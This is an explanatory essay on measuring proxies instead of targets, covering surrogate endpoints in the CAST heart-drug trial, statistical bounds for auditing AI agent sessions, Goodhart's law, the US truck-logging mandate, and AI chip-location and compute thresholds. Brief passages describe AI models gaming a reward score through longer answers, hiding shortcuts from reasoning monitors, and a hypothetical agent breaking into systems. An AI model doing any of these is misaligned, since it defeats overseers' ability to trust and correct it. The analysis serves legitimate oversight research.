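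The product of the correlations is exact if the intermediate quantity is the only link between proxy and target and the target's average changes linearly with it. *Qualitative Evaluation of Associations by the Transitivity of the Association Signs* (2014) proves that the direction of the association carries through under these conditions, and gives a counterexample in which the second relation is not linear. Even when the conditions hold, the evidence weakens quickly as links are added, since three links of 0.6 leave a correlation of only 0.22. The bound is useful when nobody has measured the proxy and the target on the same cases. A single study that does so, like the comparisons of visits with contacts during the epidemic, makes it unnecessary.

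### Drugs that improved the proxy and raised deaths

Even a strong, directly measured correlation between a proxy and its target may not hold once someone intervenes to change the proxy. Medical researchers have studied this problem most closely, because they often judge treatments by a surrogate endpoint, such as blood pressure or tumour size, instead of waiting for data on survival. Fleming and DeMets (1996) warn in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* that a measure's correlation with the outcome is not enough to make it a valid surrogate.

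Their main example is a treatment for people who have had a heart attack. Some of these patients have frequent premature beats in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers, and such irregular beats are associated with almost four times the risk of dying from cardiac complications. Doctors therefore expected suppressing the beats to save lives. Three drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, suppressed them well, and American regulators approved the drugs for patients with severe arrhythmias. More than 200,000 Americans a year eventually took them, though nobody had tested whether they reduced deaths.

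The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this under conditions that favoured the proxy, because everyone in its drug group had already responded well on that measure. According to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, a copy of the registry entry, the double-blind trial began in June 1987 at 27 centres. The patients had at least six premature beats an hour, with mild symptoms or none. Each first tried the drugs openly, and the trial continued only with the 1,727 of the first 2,309 whose premature beats a drug had suppressed. It then randomly assigned these patients to a drug or a placebo.

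The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) covered an average of ten months. Of 730 patients on encainide or flecainide, 56 had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of 725 on placebo (3.0%), so the drugs multiplied the risk of death by about 2.5. The investigators stopped both drugs. In the final count, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs and 26 of 743 on placebo had died (Journal Watch, 1991). Fleming and DeMets note that moricizine later turned out to raise the risk of death too.

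The drugs most likely affected the heart in a second way. Karakasis, Grigoriou and colleagues (2026), in *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, explain that flecainide slows electrical signals, which can set off dangerous rhythms in heart muscle short of blood. They accept the trial's result but argue that doctors have wrongly extended it to patients with different heart conditions. Nearly four in five of the trial's patients had enrolled within 30 days of a heart attack. Later observational studies found no excess deaths among some patients with stable coronary disease, though one found worse outcomes in those with obstructed arteries. Whether a proxy succeeds or fails in one population, the result may not hold in another.

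### What must hold for a change in the proxy to count

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, had proposed a strict test for surrogates in the same year as the trial's first results. A surrogate must be a measurement on which finding no difference between treatments validly implies no difference in the true outcome. Let S be the surrogate, T the true outcome and Z the treatment. Leaving out the timing of events, which Prentice also models, there are two criteria:

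1. P(T | S) ≠ P(T). The surrogate helps to predict the outcome.
2. P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S). Once the surrogate is known, the treatment provides no further information about the outcome.

Premature beats satisfied the first criterion and failed the second. The whole effect of the treatment has to go through the surrogate, so a surrogate is valid only for particular treatments. In Prentice's example, smoking records might be used to compare educational programmes against lung cancer, but could not be used to compare drugs against it. Fleming and DeMets give data on cholesterol that illustrate the same point. In 50 trials of various treatments, cholesterol fell by an average of 10% and deaths from coronary heart disease by 9%, but deaths from other causes rose by 24% and total mortality by 1%. The drug simvastatin, in contrast, lowered cholesterol by 25% and total mortality by 30%.

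The second criterion is hard to check (Molenberghs, 2002) because doing so requires data on the true outcome, which the surrogate was supposed to make unnecessary. Researchers can instead compare effects on the surrogate with effects on the outcome across many trials. For checkpoint inhibitors, a class of cancer drugs, *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes* reports a correlation of only 0.42 between effects on one surrogate endpoint and effects on survival.

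A treatment can improve a surrogate, and the surrogate can improve the outcome, while the treatment makes the outcome worse. *Criteria for surrogate end points* (Chen, Geng and Jia, 2007) named this the surrogate paradox. It can also arise outside medicine, where the "treatment" is any action taken to improve the proxy, such as a new rule or a fine. Suppose a city stops its buses to keep people apart. Boardings fall to zero, which would generally mean less contact, but the former passengers squeeze into shared taxis and contact increases.

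*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) sets out three conditions that together rule the paradox out. In the terms of a safety commitment, they are:

- Better proxy readings go with better behaviour, both with the intervention and without it.
- The intervention improves proxy readings, or at least doesn't lower the share of cases above any given level.
- Among cases with the same proxy reading, behaviour is at least as good with the intervention as without it.

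If all three conditions hold, an improvement in the proxy implies an improvement in the target behaviour, though not necessarily one of the same size. The third condition fails for the city's buses, because a day without boardings now involves more contact than a day when everyone chose to stay at home. Nobody could discover this from boarding data, since the condition concerns differences in behaviour between cases with the same reading.

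VanderWeele (2013), in *Surrogate measures and consistent surrogates*, examined how the paradox arises, and *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* takes three questions from that work. The first is whether the treatment might do harm by a route that bypasses the surrogate, as in the heart trial. The second is whether a third factor might explain why the surrogate and outcome go together. The third is whether the treatment might change the surrogate in different people from those for whom the surrogate matters. For example, a hygiene campaign could raise hand cleaning in 80 quiet wards, where it prevents few infections, and lower it in 20 intensive care wards, where it prevents many. Average hand cleaning would rise, but infections might rise too.

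### What a clean sample rules out

An auditor who finds no violations in n sessions of an AI agent, chosen at random from real use, can still estimate an upper bound on p, the true share of sessions with a violation. The probability that all n sessions are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%. A higher rate could still produce a clean sample, but less than one time in 20. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule, for samples of more than 30, to surgeons reporting operations without complications.

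For 3,000 clean sessions, the bound is 0.1%. If the agent runs a million sessions a day, the sample is compatible with up to 1,000 violations a day. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) likewise multiplies the failure rate by the number of queries to predict how many failures a model will produce in use.

The bound is not an estimate of the rate, which may be zero. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using upper bounds to make later decisions conservative can backfire, and recommends combining the data with whatever else is known. After 3,000 clean sessions, even an analyst who began by treating every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely would expect about 333 violations a day, a third of the bound. Drug regulators also use the 3/n rule to assign frequencies to some side effects, and *Exploring the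 scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that this can make side effects absent from the trials look more common than they are.

Other errors make the bound too low. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers who see zero reported harms to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for them. If the auditor notices only half of all violations, the bound doubles to 0.2%. The rule also assumes independent sessions. Suppose the 3,000 sessions came from 120 customers, 25 from each, and sessions from the same customer have a correlation of 0.1. The standard correction, which Kaur applies to AI tests, divides the sample by 1 + (25 − 1) × 0.1 = 3.4. This leaves the equivalent of about 880 independent sessions and raises the bound to roughly 0.34%, or 3,400 violations a day. A bare "0%" supports no bound, because without a denominator or a rounding rule it may not even mean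 zero events, as *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out.

The rule fails if the sample doesn't come from real use. Suppose that 2% of real sessions involve an expired password, and that in half of these the agent breaks into the system. A million sessions a day would then include 10,000 violations. A test set without expired passwords would show no violations, whether it held 3,000 sessions or 3 million. In general, however large the sample, the upper bound on the violation rate in real use can't be lower than the share of real use that is of a kind the sample could not include. Kaur proves the extreme case, in which a clean test places no limit on harm in deployment unless something is known about how the test cases relate to real ones.

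A proxy can be only loosely related to the behaviour it stands for. Kaur compared the prompts in two public safety tests with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. But the queries came from ordinary use, so the test prompts may still resemble what attackers write. Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks with which to check this.

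A clean sample also has a likelihood ratio, which shrinks as the violation becomes rarer, so a test large enough to give good evidence about common failures can give almost none about rare ones. In Kaur's calculations, a clean run of 520 prompts favours a harm rate of 0.5% over one of 1% by about 14 to 1, but favours 0.05% over 0.1% by only 1.3 to 1.

### From the group to the individual

Even a perfect random sample describes the group it came from, not any one member. Suppose the million daily sessions belong to 1,000 customers with 1,000 sessions each, and there are 1,000 violations a day. Every customer's agent might commit one violation a day, or a single customer's agent might commit one in every session while the other 999 commit none. The average rate is 0.1% in both cases, but an auditor should reach opposite verdicts on almost all the customers.

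In Bayes' rule, a group average can supply the starting probability, such as 80% if 80% of parties comply. This probability is the same for every member, so it does not help distinguish compliers from violators. The average does limit how many frequent violators there can be. If 100 drivers who drive equally often keep to a rule 97% of the time on average, at most three of them can be breaking it all the time.

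The same limit applies to average effects. At the placebo group's death rate, about 22 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide would have died anyway, so the drugs probably caused around 34 of the 56 deaths, but the trial data aren't enough to tell which ones. A treatment can also harm some people even when its average effect is good. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (2017) describes a case in which a treatment harms some people even though it worsens nobody's surrogate and the surrogate harms nobody's outcome.

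Judging one party therefore requires evidence from that party, which can take a lot of work to gather. A random sample of 3,000 sessions contains about three from each of the 1,000 customers, and three clean sessions are compatible with an agent that commits violations in up to 63% of its sessions. To lower that bound to 0.1% for each customer, the auditor would need to examine 3 million sessions.

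## What changes when people are judged by the proxy

Transport figures in 2020 had no consequences for individual passengers, so passengers had no reason to care what the figures showed. A truck driver has a strong reason to care about a logbook, because an inspector who finds too many hours in it can take the driver off the road. When a measurement brings rewards or penalties, people may try to improve the measurement without changing the behaviour it is meant to track. Violators gain the most from doing this, so a pass becomes weaker evidence of compliance.

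### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy in 1975, observed that any regularity in the data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in *Embedded Agency* (2019)). Most people now know Goodhart's law in a blunter form, which opens *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024): "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Goodhart was more careful, describing a tendency and leaving open how quickly and how badly a given measure will fail.

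Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who worked on evaluating social programmes, made a similar point about public policy in the 1970s. Campbell's law holds that the more a quantitative indicator matters for social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the process it is meant to monitor. The claim about distorting the process goes beyond Goodhart's law. When schools teach to a test, the scores become a worse guide to what pupils know, and the teaching may get worse too.

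David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant later distinguished four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) defines each briefly. The mildest, regressional Goodhart, occurs whenever the proxy and the goal correlate imperfectly. Suppose a regulator inspects 20 trips by each haulage firm and gives an award to every firm without a violation. A firm that breaks the rules on 5% of its trips has a 36% chance of winning. The winners as a group will look worse next year, even if no firm gamed the inspections. *Embedded Agency* treats this as the easiest of the four to correct, since a regulator can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much to discount a good result.

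The damage from such errors depends on how large they can get. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* uses a simple model, M = G + ξ, in which the measure M is the goal G plus an error ξ. If the errors are normally distributed, choosing the highest scores still tends to select for the goal, though less than it appears to. For example, if the goal and the error are independent and normally distributed with equal spread, a firm that scores 10 points above average on the measure is, on average, 5 points above average on the goal. But if extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme values of the goal, then among the top scorers, firms with higher scores do worse on the goal on average.

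Extremal Goodhart occurs when the relation between proxy and goal changes at extreme values of the proxy. Among factories that report between 10 and 50 near misses a year, those with fewer reports may well be safer. But a regulator who picks a factory with no reports as the safest may have chosen one where near misses happen and nobody records them.

Well-run haulage firms probably have cleaner trucks and fewer crashes, because good management produces both. If a regulator rewarded clean trucks, firms would clean their trucks, but the crashes would continue. This is causal Goodhart, and the remedy is to test whether changing the proxy changes the outcome, as the heart drug trial did. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of AI models trained to raise a score, gives answer length as an example. Informative answers tend to be long, so a score may come to favour length,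 and the model then produces longer answers that are no better.

In adversarial Goodhart, someone deliberately manipulates the proxy, as when a driver drives for 13 hours and writes 10 in the logbook. Collecting more logbook entries does not help, because the driver can falsify those too, so the verifier needs a record the driver does not control.

### Measured and unmeasured care

A reward can do harm even when the measure is accurate and nobody cheats. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, two economists, explained why in 1991 with a model of workers who have several tasks, only some of which their employer can measure. In a simple version, a worker splits 10 units of effort between measured care m and unmeasured care u, and unmeasured care does twice as much for safety:

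safety = m + 2u

Suppose the worker starts with 4 units of measured care and 6 of unmeasured care, so safety is 16. The employer then offers a bonus for measured care, and the worker shifts to 8 units of measured care and 2 of unmeasured care. The employer correctly records that measured care has doubled, but safety has fallen to 12.

The bonus might also make the worker try harder overall. But with 8 units of measured care, unmeasured care must be at least 4 for safety to get back to 16, so total effort would have to rise from 10 units to at least 12. In general, the reward improves safety only if m rises by more than twice as much as u falls.

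Strong incentives on a measured task are a mistake when it competes for time or attention with an unmeasured task that is very important. Holmström and Milgrom showed that it may then be best to pay no bonus at all. This result assumes that people on a fixed wage still do a reasonable amount of work, as many do. Strong incentives are much safer when care with one task helps with the other, as when a driver who walks round the truck to check its lights also notices a flat tyre. An employer can also give the two tasks to different people.

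The worker's move from (4, 6) to (8, 2) involved no misconduct, but the same pressure can also cause displacement, a shift of misconduct from what a verifier measures to what it does not measure. For instance, if a developer penalises a model for mentioning shortcuts in its written reasoning, the model may take the same shortcuts without mentioning them.

### Logging devices in American trucks

The best-measured case of possible displacement comes from American trucking. *The Hours of Service (HOS) Rule for Commercial Truck Drivers* (Congressional Research Service, 2020) describes the limits then in force. A driver could drive for at most 11 hours within a 14-hour working window, and then had to take 10 hours off. The rule also limited time on duty to 60 hours in seven days or 70 in eight.

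These limits are meant to keep tired drivers off the road, but there is no test for fatigue like the blood-alcohol test for drinking, so regulators count working hours instead. The count leaves out what drivers do with their time off. In 2014 a truck ran into a stationary limousine bus in New Jersey, killing one passenger and seriously injuring four other people. The truck's driver had driven a private car for 12 hours, from Georgia to Delaware, before starting work.

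For decades, drivers recorded their hours by hand in logbooks so easy to falsify that some people called them comic books. Most long-haul drivers are paid by the mile or load, so they earn more by working longer hours. In surveys, between 40% and 75% of drivers admitted to breaking the rules, depending on what counted as a violation.

An electronic logging device connects to the truck's engine and records driving time automatically, so drivers no longer record it themselves. It keeps at least seven days of data and transmits them to an inspector at the roadside. It is less useful for tracking other work, such as loading, which inspectors still have to check against receipts and dispatch records. It also does not monitor many driving behaviours, such as following too closely.

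Congress required the devices in 2012, and the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) wrote the detailed rule. FMCSA (2015) estimated that the rule would prevent 1,844 crashes, 562 injuries and 26 deaths a year. The projected benefits were about $3 billion a year, with less than a fifth coming from safety and the rest from reduced paperwork. Drivers had to use the devices from 18 December 2017, with exceptions including trucks from before model year 2000. Strict enforcement began on 1 April 2018.

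Several earlier studies gave the safety estimate some support, having found fewer crashes in fleets that installed the devices voluntarily. But a carrier that volunteers for monitoring may have safer managers and drivers to begin with, and its drivers may have less to lose from keeping to the limits. The mandate mostly affected carriers that had not volunteered.

### What happened to violations and crashes

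Alex Scott, Andrew Balthrop and Jason Miller studied the mandate using data on four million roadside inspections and all federally recordable crashes from 1 January 2017 to 1 September 2018. Many large carriers had installed devices years earlier, so the mandate changed little for them. The researchers used eight of these carriers as a control group, according to the University of Arkansas's summary of the published study. Bad weather, for example, should raise crashes among small and large carriers alike, so a difference between the groups is better evidence of an effect than a rise among small carriers alone.

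Hours violations fell sharply. *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?*, the three researchers' account of their early results in MHL News, reports that before the mandate, 10.6% of inspections of independent owner-operators found an intentional violation, such as a false log or too many hours at the wheel. That share fell to 8.0% in the first months and to 6.0% under strict enforcement, a total drop of 43%. For all carriers, the share of inspections with a violation fell from 6% to 3.8% and then to 2.5%, according to Supply Chain Dive.

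By contrast, owner-operators' unsafe-driving violations rose from an average of 248 a week in the first eight months of 2017 to 356 a week in the same months of 2018. The table compares those months for carriers of different sizes.

| Carriers | Change in weekly unsafe-driving violations | Change in weekly crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Independent owner-operators | +43.4% | +11.6% |
| Two to six trucks | +18.6% | Similar to owner-operators |
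| Large carriers | +6.5% | Slight fall, not statistically significant |

These are simple comparisons of one year with the next. The University of Arkansas's summary of the published study gives a smaller rise in unsafe-driving violations for carriers with a single truck, 26%, presumably because the study adjusts for other changes. It reports only that crashes among small carriers did not decrease and may have increased.

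Scott and colleagues suggest that drivers who could no longer work extra hours tried to work faster. A driver who used to cover 720 miles in 12 hours, averaging 60 miles an hour, would have to average more than 65 to cover them in 11. Delays make this worse, because drivers often wait unpaid for hours at warehouses while the 14-hour window keeps running. FreightWaves' *Federal law designed to make trucking safer may have aggravated worst issues* cites a federal study in which 15 more minutes of waiting was associated with a 6.2% higher expected crash rate.

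If this explanation is right, the drivers acted like the worker in the multitask model, improving on the measured task, hours, but driving less carefully, which the devices did not measure. This trade-off was probably bad for safety, because research has linked fatal crashes much more strongly to unsafe driving than to fatigue.

### Other explanations

Small carriers may have had more crashes in 2018 because they drove more. Scott and colleagues adjusted for national freight volumes and for newly registered carriers, and their conclusion held. But a national index cannot show whether small carriers took a larger share of the freight, so extra mileage could still explain some or all of their additional crashes. It is much less likely to explain the unsafe driving, because even if owner-operators drove 11.6% more miles, their violations per mile would have risen by more than a quarter.

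Inspectors might also have become more likely to notice bad driving. FMCSA's *The Electronic Logging Devices Oversight Report to Congress* (2023) says the devices reduce the time officials spend on logs and free them for other enforcement. This would affect small carriers most, because large ones already had electronic logs. The researchers accounted for the number of inspections, but not for what inspectors did with the time they saved. Some of the recorded rise could therefore be better detection, though detection alone can't easily explain a rise this large.

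The control group is another weakness. Large carriers can leave a trailer at a customer's site and collect a loaded one, while an owner-operator often has to wait for loading. A busy year could therefore put more pressure on small carriers than on large ones even without a mandate. The study also has only eight control carriers by the university's count, or seven according to Lockridge (2022) in *ELD Mandate*.

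Less than nine months of data is also a short time to judge a rule meant to prevent a small share of crashes. According to Land Line's *ELD mandate hasn’t reduced crashes, study reveals*, there were 1,717 truck crashes a week before the mandate. FMCSA had promised to prevent about 35 a week, or 2%. The count rose to 1,912 during the first months, which fell in winter, then dropped to 1,703 under strict enforcement, which began in spring. Swings of this size could easily hide a 2% reduction. The results for small carriers are more informative, since their hours improved the most and most of the prevented crashes should have been theirs.

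Land Line belongs to the Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, which had fought the mandate. The association's research foundation welcomed the study but noted that states can take months to report their data, and that nobody could tell which carriers in the database were exempt. Both problems would tend to hide an increase among small carriers rather than create one, because late reports make the most recent crash counts too low and exempt carriers dilute any effect of the devices.

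In CCJ's *An alternative take on speeding violation rates under the ELD mandate*, Steve Bryan, the head of the data firm Vigillo, disputes the finding on speeding. He compares the eight months before strict enforcement with the eight months after it and reports a "very dramatic decrease" in speeding violations across the industry. But the mandate was already in force for more than three months of the earlier period, and the two periods cover different seasons. An industry-wide total can also fall while violations by owner-operators rise. Bryan attributes the decrease to many carriers buying tracking systems along with their logging devices, because drivers slow down when their office can see their speed. This fits the multitask model well, since speed had become a measured task too in those fleets, but not for owner-operators, who have no office watching their speed.

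Other critics argued that the researchers should have counted only crashes that involved fatigue. Balthrop replied that such crashes are difficult to measure, and that violations are a less noisy sign of how people drive. Another reason to count all crashes is that the mandate may have made drivers less tired but more hurried. Fatigue crashes could then fall while total crashes rose, and counting only fatigue crashes would make the mandate look successful.

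The evidence for displacement among small carriers in 2018 is therefore fairly good, but the evidence that the mandate caused more crashes is weak. Neither the study nor its critics found any sign that crashes fell in line with hours violations.

### After the first year

FMCSA had not seen the study when it came out and declined to comment, according to FreightWaves' *Research reveals mixed ELD safety effects*. The agency's report to Congress four years later did not settle the matter. In that report, the share of driver inspections that found an hours-limit violation was 1.19% in December 2017 and about 0.77% in December 2021. These figures are lower than the researchers' because they cover fewer kinds of violation. FreightWaves had found a figure of 0.52% for November 2018 on the agency's website, so more than a third of the early improvement had been lost by December 2021.

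FMCSA declined to estimate the effect on crashes because too much else had changed, including the hours rules in September 2020 and the pandemic exemptions. It still stated that better compliance reduces the risk of fatigue-related crashes, but it inferred this from the proxy and gave no crash data to support it.

Later figures are no more encouraging, but without a control group they are poor evidence. Land Line's *ELDs increased compliance, but what about safety?* (2023) reports 4,587 fatal crashes involving large trucks or buses in 2017 and 4,588 in 2020. FreightWaves reports that the share of drivers with speeding violations rose from 4.45% in 2018 to 5.07% through 2023. Overdrive's *FMCSA to Congress* describes another report, in which FMCSA said that hours violations rose noticeably after the 2020 changes while crashes and deaths stayed mostly flat. Hours violations fell in 2018 and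 rose after 2020 without any clear matching change in crashes, though the pandemic makes the second period especially hard to interpret.

Falsification has also returned through the logging devices themselves. Manufacturers certify their own devices, and some have sold ones that let drivers alter their recorded hours. A falsified record makes a driver look compliant to an inspector, so this cheating lowers the official violation rate. FMCSA removed 38 devices from its approved list in 2025, over 80% more than in 2024, according to FreightWaves' *FMCSA purges dozens of ELDs amid compliance crackdown* (2026). In November 2026 it removed 121 at once, in what it called a crackdown on devices that fraudsters used to get round rest periods. It reinstated one within a week, according to Land Line's *ELD reinstated after feds pull over 100 devices from approved list* (2026).

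A regulator can respond to displacement by also controlling the neglected behaviour, or by easing the pressure that causes it. In *Supporting America's Truck Drivers* (2026), FMCSA moved away from the first approach by withdrawing a proposal for speed limiters on heavy vehicles, arguing that trucks slower than the surrounding traffic are a hazard. To try the second, it introduced two pilot programmes to study whether drivers are safer with more control over their schedules. Scott and colleagues had suggested more flexible hours in their early account.

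Judging carriers by their crashes instead of their hours creates its own incentives. FMCSA lets carriers apply to have crashes they could not have prevented left out of their safety scores. Lockridge reports Scott and Balthrop's finding that carriers with one truck disputed 23 of their 15,935 crashes, or 0.1%, while carriers with more than 5,000 trucks disputed 763 of 8,291, or 9.2%. Large carriers have staff for the paperwork and customers who look at the scores. The difference in reporting made large firms look 25% safer relative to independent drivers, but the adjusted figures were no better at predicting future crashes. The comparison would have been misleading even if every dispute had been honest.

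## Chip location, training compute and training loss as limits on AI development

Trucking regulators count working hours because they have no roadside test for fatigue. Similarly, governments that want to limit dangerous AI can't measure how dangerous a model will be before a developer has built it. Officials and developers have therefore proposed limits on things that are easier to measure: where the chips are, how much computation goes into training a model, and how well the model predicts text. All of these describe how a developer makes a model, so a verifier needs further evidence to conclude anything about what the model will do.

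### Where the chips are

Developers train advanced models on specialised chips, most of which Nvidia designs. The United States restricts exports of the best ones to China, but a buyer can order chips legally for a data centre in Singapore and then ship them to China. Location checks are supposed to detect such transfers.

In a timed check, a server at a known location sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key in its hardware and sends it back, which shows that the reply comes from that particular chip. The server also measures how long the exchange takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so in a 10-millisecond round trip they cover at most 2,000 km, and the chip can be at most half that distance away:

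distance ≤ 200 km/ms × 10 ms ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

The true distance is usually much shorter, because cables take detours, networks get congested and the chip needs time to sign. A smuggler can't make a distant chip look close by relaying its replies, since a relay only adds delay. (Radio signals travel about 300 km per millisecond, so a verifier who wants to allow for a radio link should use 1,500 km.)

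This limit is more useful when the server is far from China. The nearest large Chinese territory to Singapore, the island of Hainan, is nearly 2,000 km away, so a chip that replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds cannot be on Hainan or the Chinese mainland. Hanoi is only about 140 km from the Chinese border, so a server there would need a reply within about 1.4 milliseconds to rule out China, and an ordinary network delay could make an honest customer fail the check.

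A quick reply is therefore strong evidence that a chip is nearby, but a slow reply is weak evidence that it has moved. No reply is even harder to interpret, because the chip may be broken, in storage or running on a smuggler's network with no internet connection. The check also fails if someone copies the secret key out of the chip, because a small device in Singapore could then send the replies expected from a chip that is actually in Shenzhen.

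Congress is close to making location checks on advanced AI chips compulsory. The Chip Security Act would require chipmakers to track the chips and notify the government if they suspect that any have reached prohibited users (The Standard, *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*). The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill in March 2026 (Asianet Newsable, *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*). On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott became the last of the responsible lawmakers to agree to attach it to the annual defence bill, according to people familiar with the talks (The Business Times, *US Congress moves closer to adopting tougher China AI chip curbs*). Congress still has to pass the defence bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

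The Chip Security Act would accept inspections of the buildings or sworn statements from companies as well as timed signals, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), which draws on reporting by MIT Technology Review. Both alternatives are much weaker evidence than timed signals. A sworn statement exposes a liar to prosecution, but it does not measure where the chips are. Signals are the hardest of these options to evade, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American research centre, found in September that they are also the cheapest.

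People disagree about whether the signals are practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March, arguing that its requirements were untested and might not be feasible. Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could comply, but they never put this in writing and the company has not confirmed it.

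Nvidia's own products make Foster's account plausible. In December 2025 the company presented Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips, and confirmed that the software could show which country the chips were in. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require some AI cloud providers outside the United States to use the software for audits by the US Commerce Department, and would also check customers' sites after delivery. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the software covers more than 100,000 chips. Nvidia sells millions of these chips each year, so most are probably not covered. Smugglers also have a strong reason to avoid the software, so a clean record among monitored chips is weak evidence about the rest. The early studies of electronic logbooks had the same problem, because they covered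 only trucking fleets that had volunteered.

Even location checks on every chip would not identify who uses the chips or for what. Suppose a data centre in Malaysia has 10,000 advanced chips and rents them over the internet to a developer in Beijing. The chips would pass every location check while the developer trained a model on hardware it could not legally buy. The Standard describes Chinese companies renting time on Nvidia chips in overseas data centres as a growing workaround, so the export limits have partly shifted Chinese companies from buying chips to renting them.

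The Remote Access Security Act, another bill before Congress, would give the Commerce Department authority over such rentals. For now, the department is relying on location. On 17 November it announced restrictions on sending advanced chips to Malaysia, Thailand, Singapore and other parts of Southeast Asia. These restrictions make renting harder, but they also affect buyers there who have no Chinese customers. Even if regulators had a list of customers, they could not tell from it whether a customer was training a new model, running an old one or forecasting the weather.

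### How much computation goes into a model

A verifier who knows how many chips a site has can at least calculate how much training compute they could supply. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A chip like Nvidia's H100 can sustain about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so the 10,000 chips in Malaysia could perform 10²⁵ operations in about 29 days and 10²⁶ in 290.

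Developers can also estimate compute before they start. For a standard language model, training takes about six operations per parameter (a number inside the model that training adjusts) for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text therefore needs about

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations.

This model would be above the threshold in European law and well below the one in California. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Its developer must then notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents, but can argue that the model does not pose systemic risk. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, applies to those whose training took more than 10²⁶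 operations. Both laws allow developers to exceed the threshold but impose obligations on those that do.

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made the best-known case for such thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). Models trained with more compute are generally more capable, and more capable models can do more harm. Compute is also a single number that a developer knows before training begins and that outsiders can in principle verify, for example through the company that rents out the chips. Tests of dangerous capabilities have none of these advantages, because they require a finished model and depend on the testers' skill. But Heim and Koessler considered compute an imperfect proxy for risk. They recommended using it first to identify models that deserve a closer look, and warned against using it alone to decide what safeguards a model needs.

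Such a filter works only if few dangerous models fall below the threshold. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that many of the most capable models probably do. *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, reports a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. These included some that advanced the frontier, and some took far fewer operations. McCandlish also said that a recent incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, escaped regulation because the law was based only on this threshold.

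McCandlish also said that outsiders had generally overestimated how much compute Anthropic used, which weakens part of the case for compute thresholds. Compute may be easy to verify with access to a developer's records, but most developers keep the figures secret for competitive reasons, and outside estimates were apparently wrong even for one of the industry's most closely watched companies.

The main cause of the gap is progress in algorithms, which lets developers get the same capability from less computation. If efficiency triples every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 3.3 × 10²⁵ next year and would fall below even the European threshold within three years. A fixed threshold therefore covers fewer and fewer of the models it was written for. Developers can also train a small model on a large one's answers, which transfers some of the large model's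 ability for a fraction of the compute.

Developers first pretrain a model to predict a huge collection of text, then train it to be useful, largely through reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good answers and successful actions. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) objected that laws on frontier AI mostly assume that progress comes from larger pretraining runs, whereas developers were turning to models that reason at length before they answer. A model allowed to think for an hour instead of a minute may solve much harder problems, but its training compute stays the same.

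Anthropic supported SB 53 but called its 10²⁶ threshold a starting point, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors and so has more models between the two thresholds. The lower threshold is a clear improvement if crossing it leads only to reports and evaluations, since examining a few harmless models is a small burden. But it would offset only about two years of progress at the rate in the example above. It would also be a much worse basis for a ban, which would stop harmless models as well as dangerous ones.

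### What training loss measures

Loss is a measure of how badly a model predicts text, so it can register progress from better algorithms as well as from more compute. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model "I really like" and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The tester does this for every token, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and averages the results. The average is the cross-entropy loss:

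loss = −(1/N) × [ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N]

Here N is the number of tokens, and p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. If a model gave one token a probability of 50% and another 25%, the two terms are 0.69 and 1.39, and the loss is their average, 1.04. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0.

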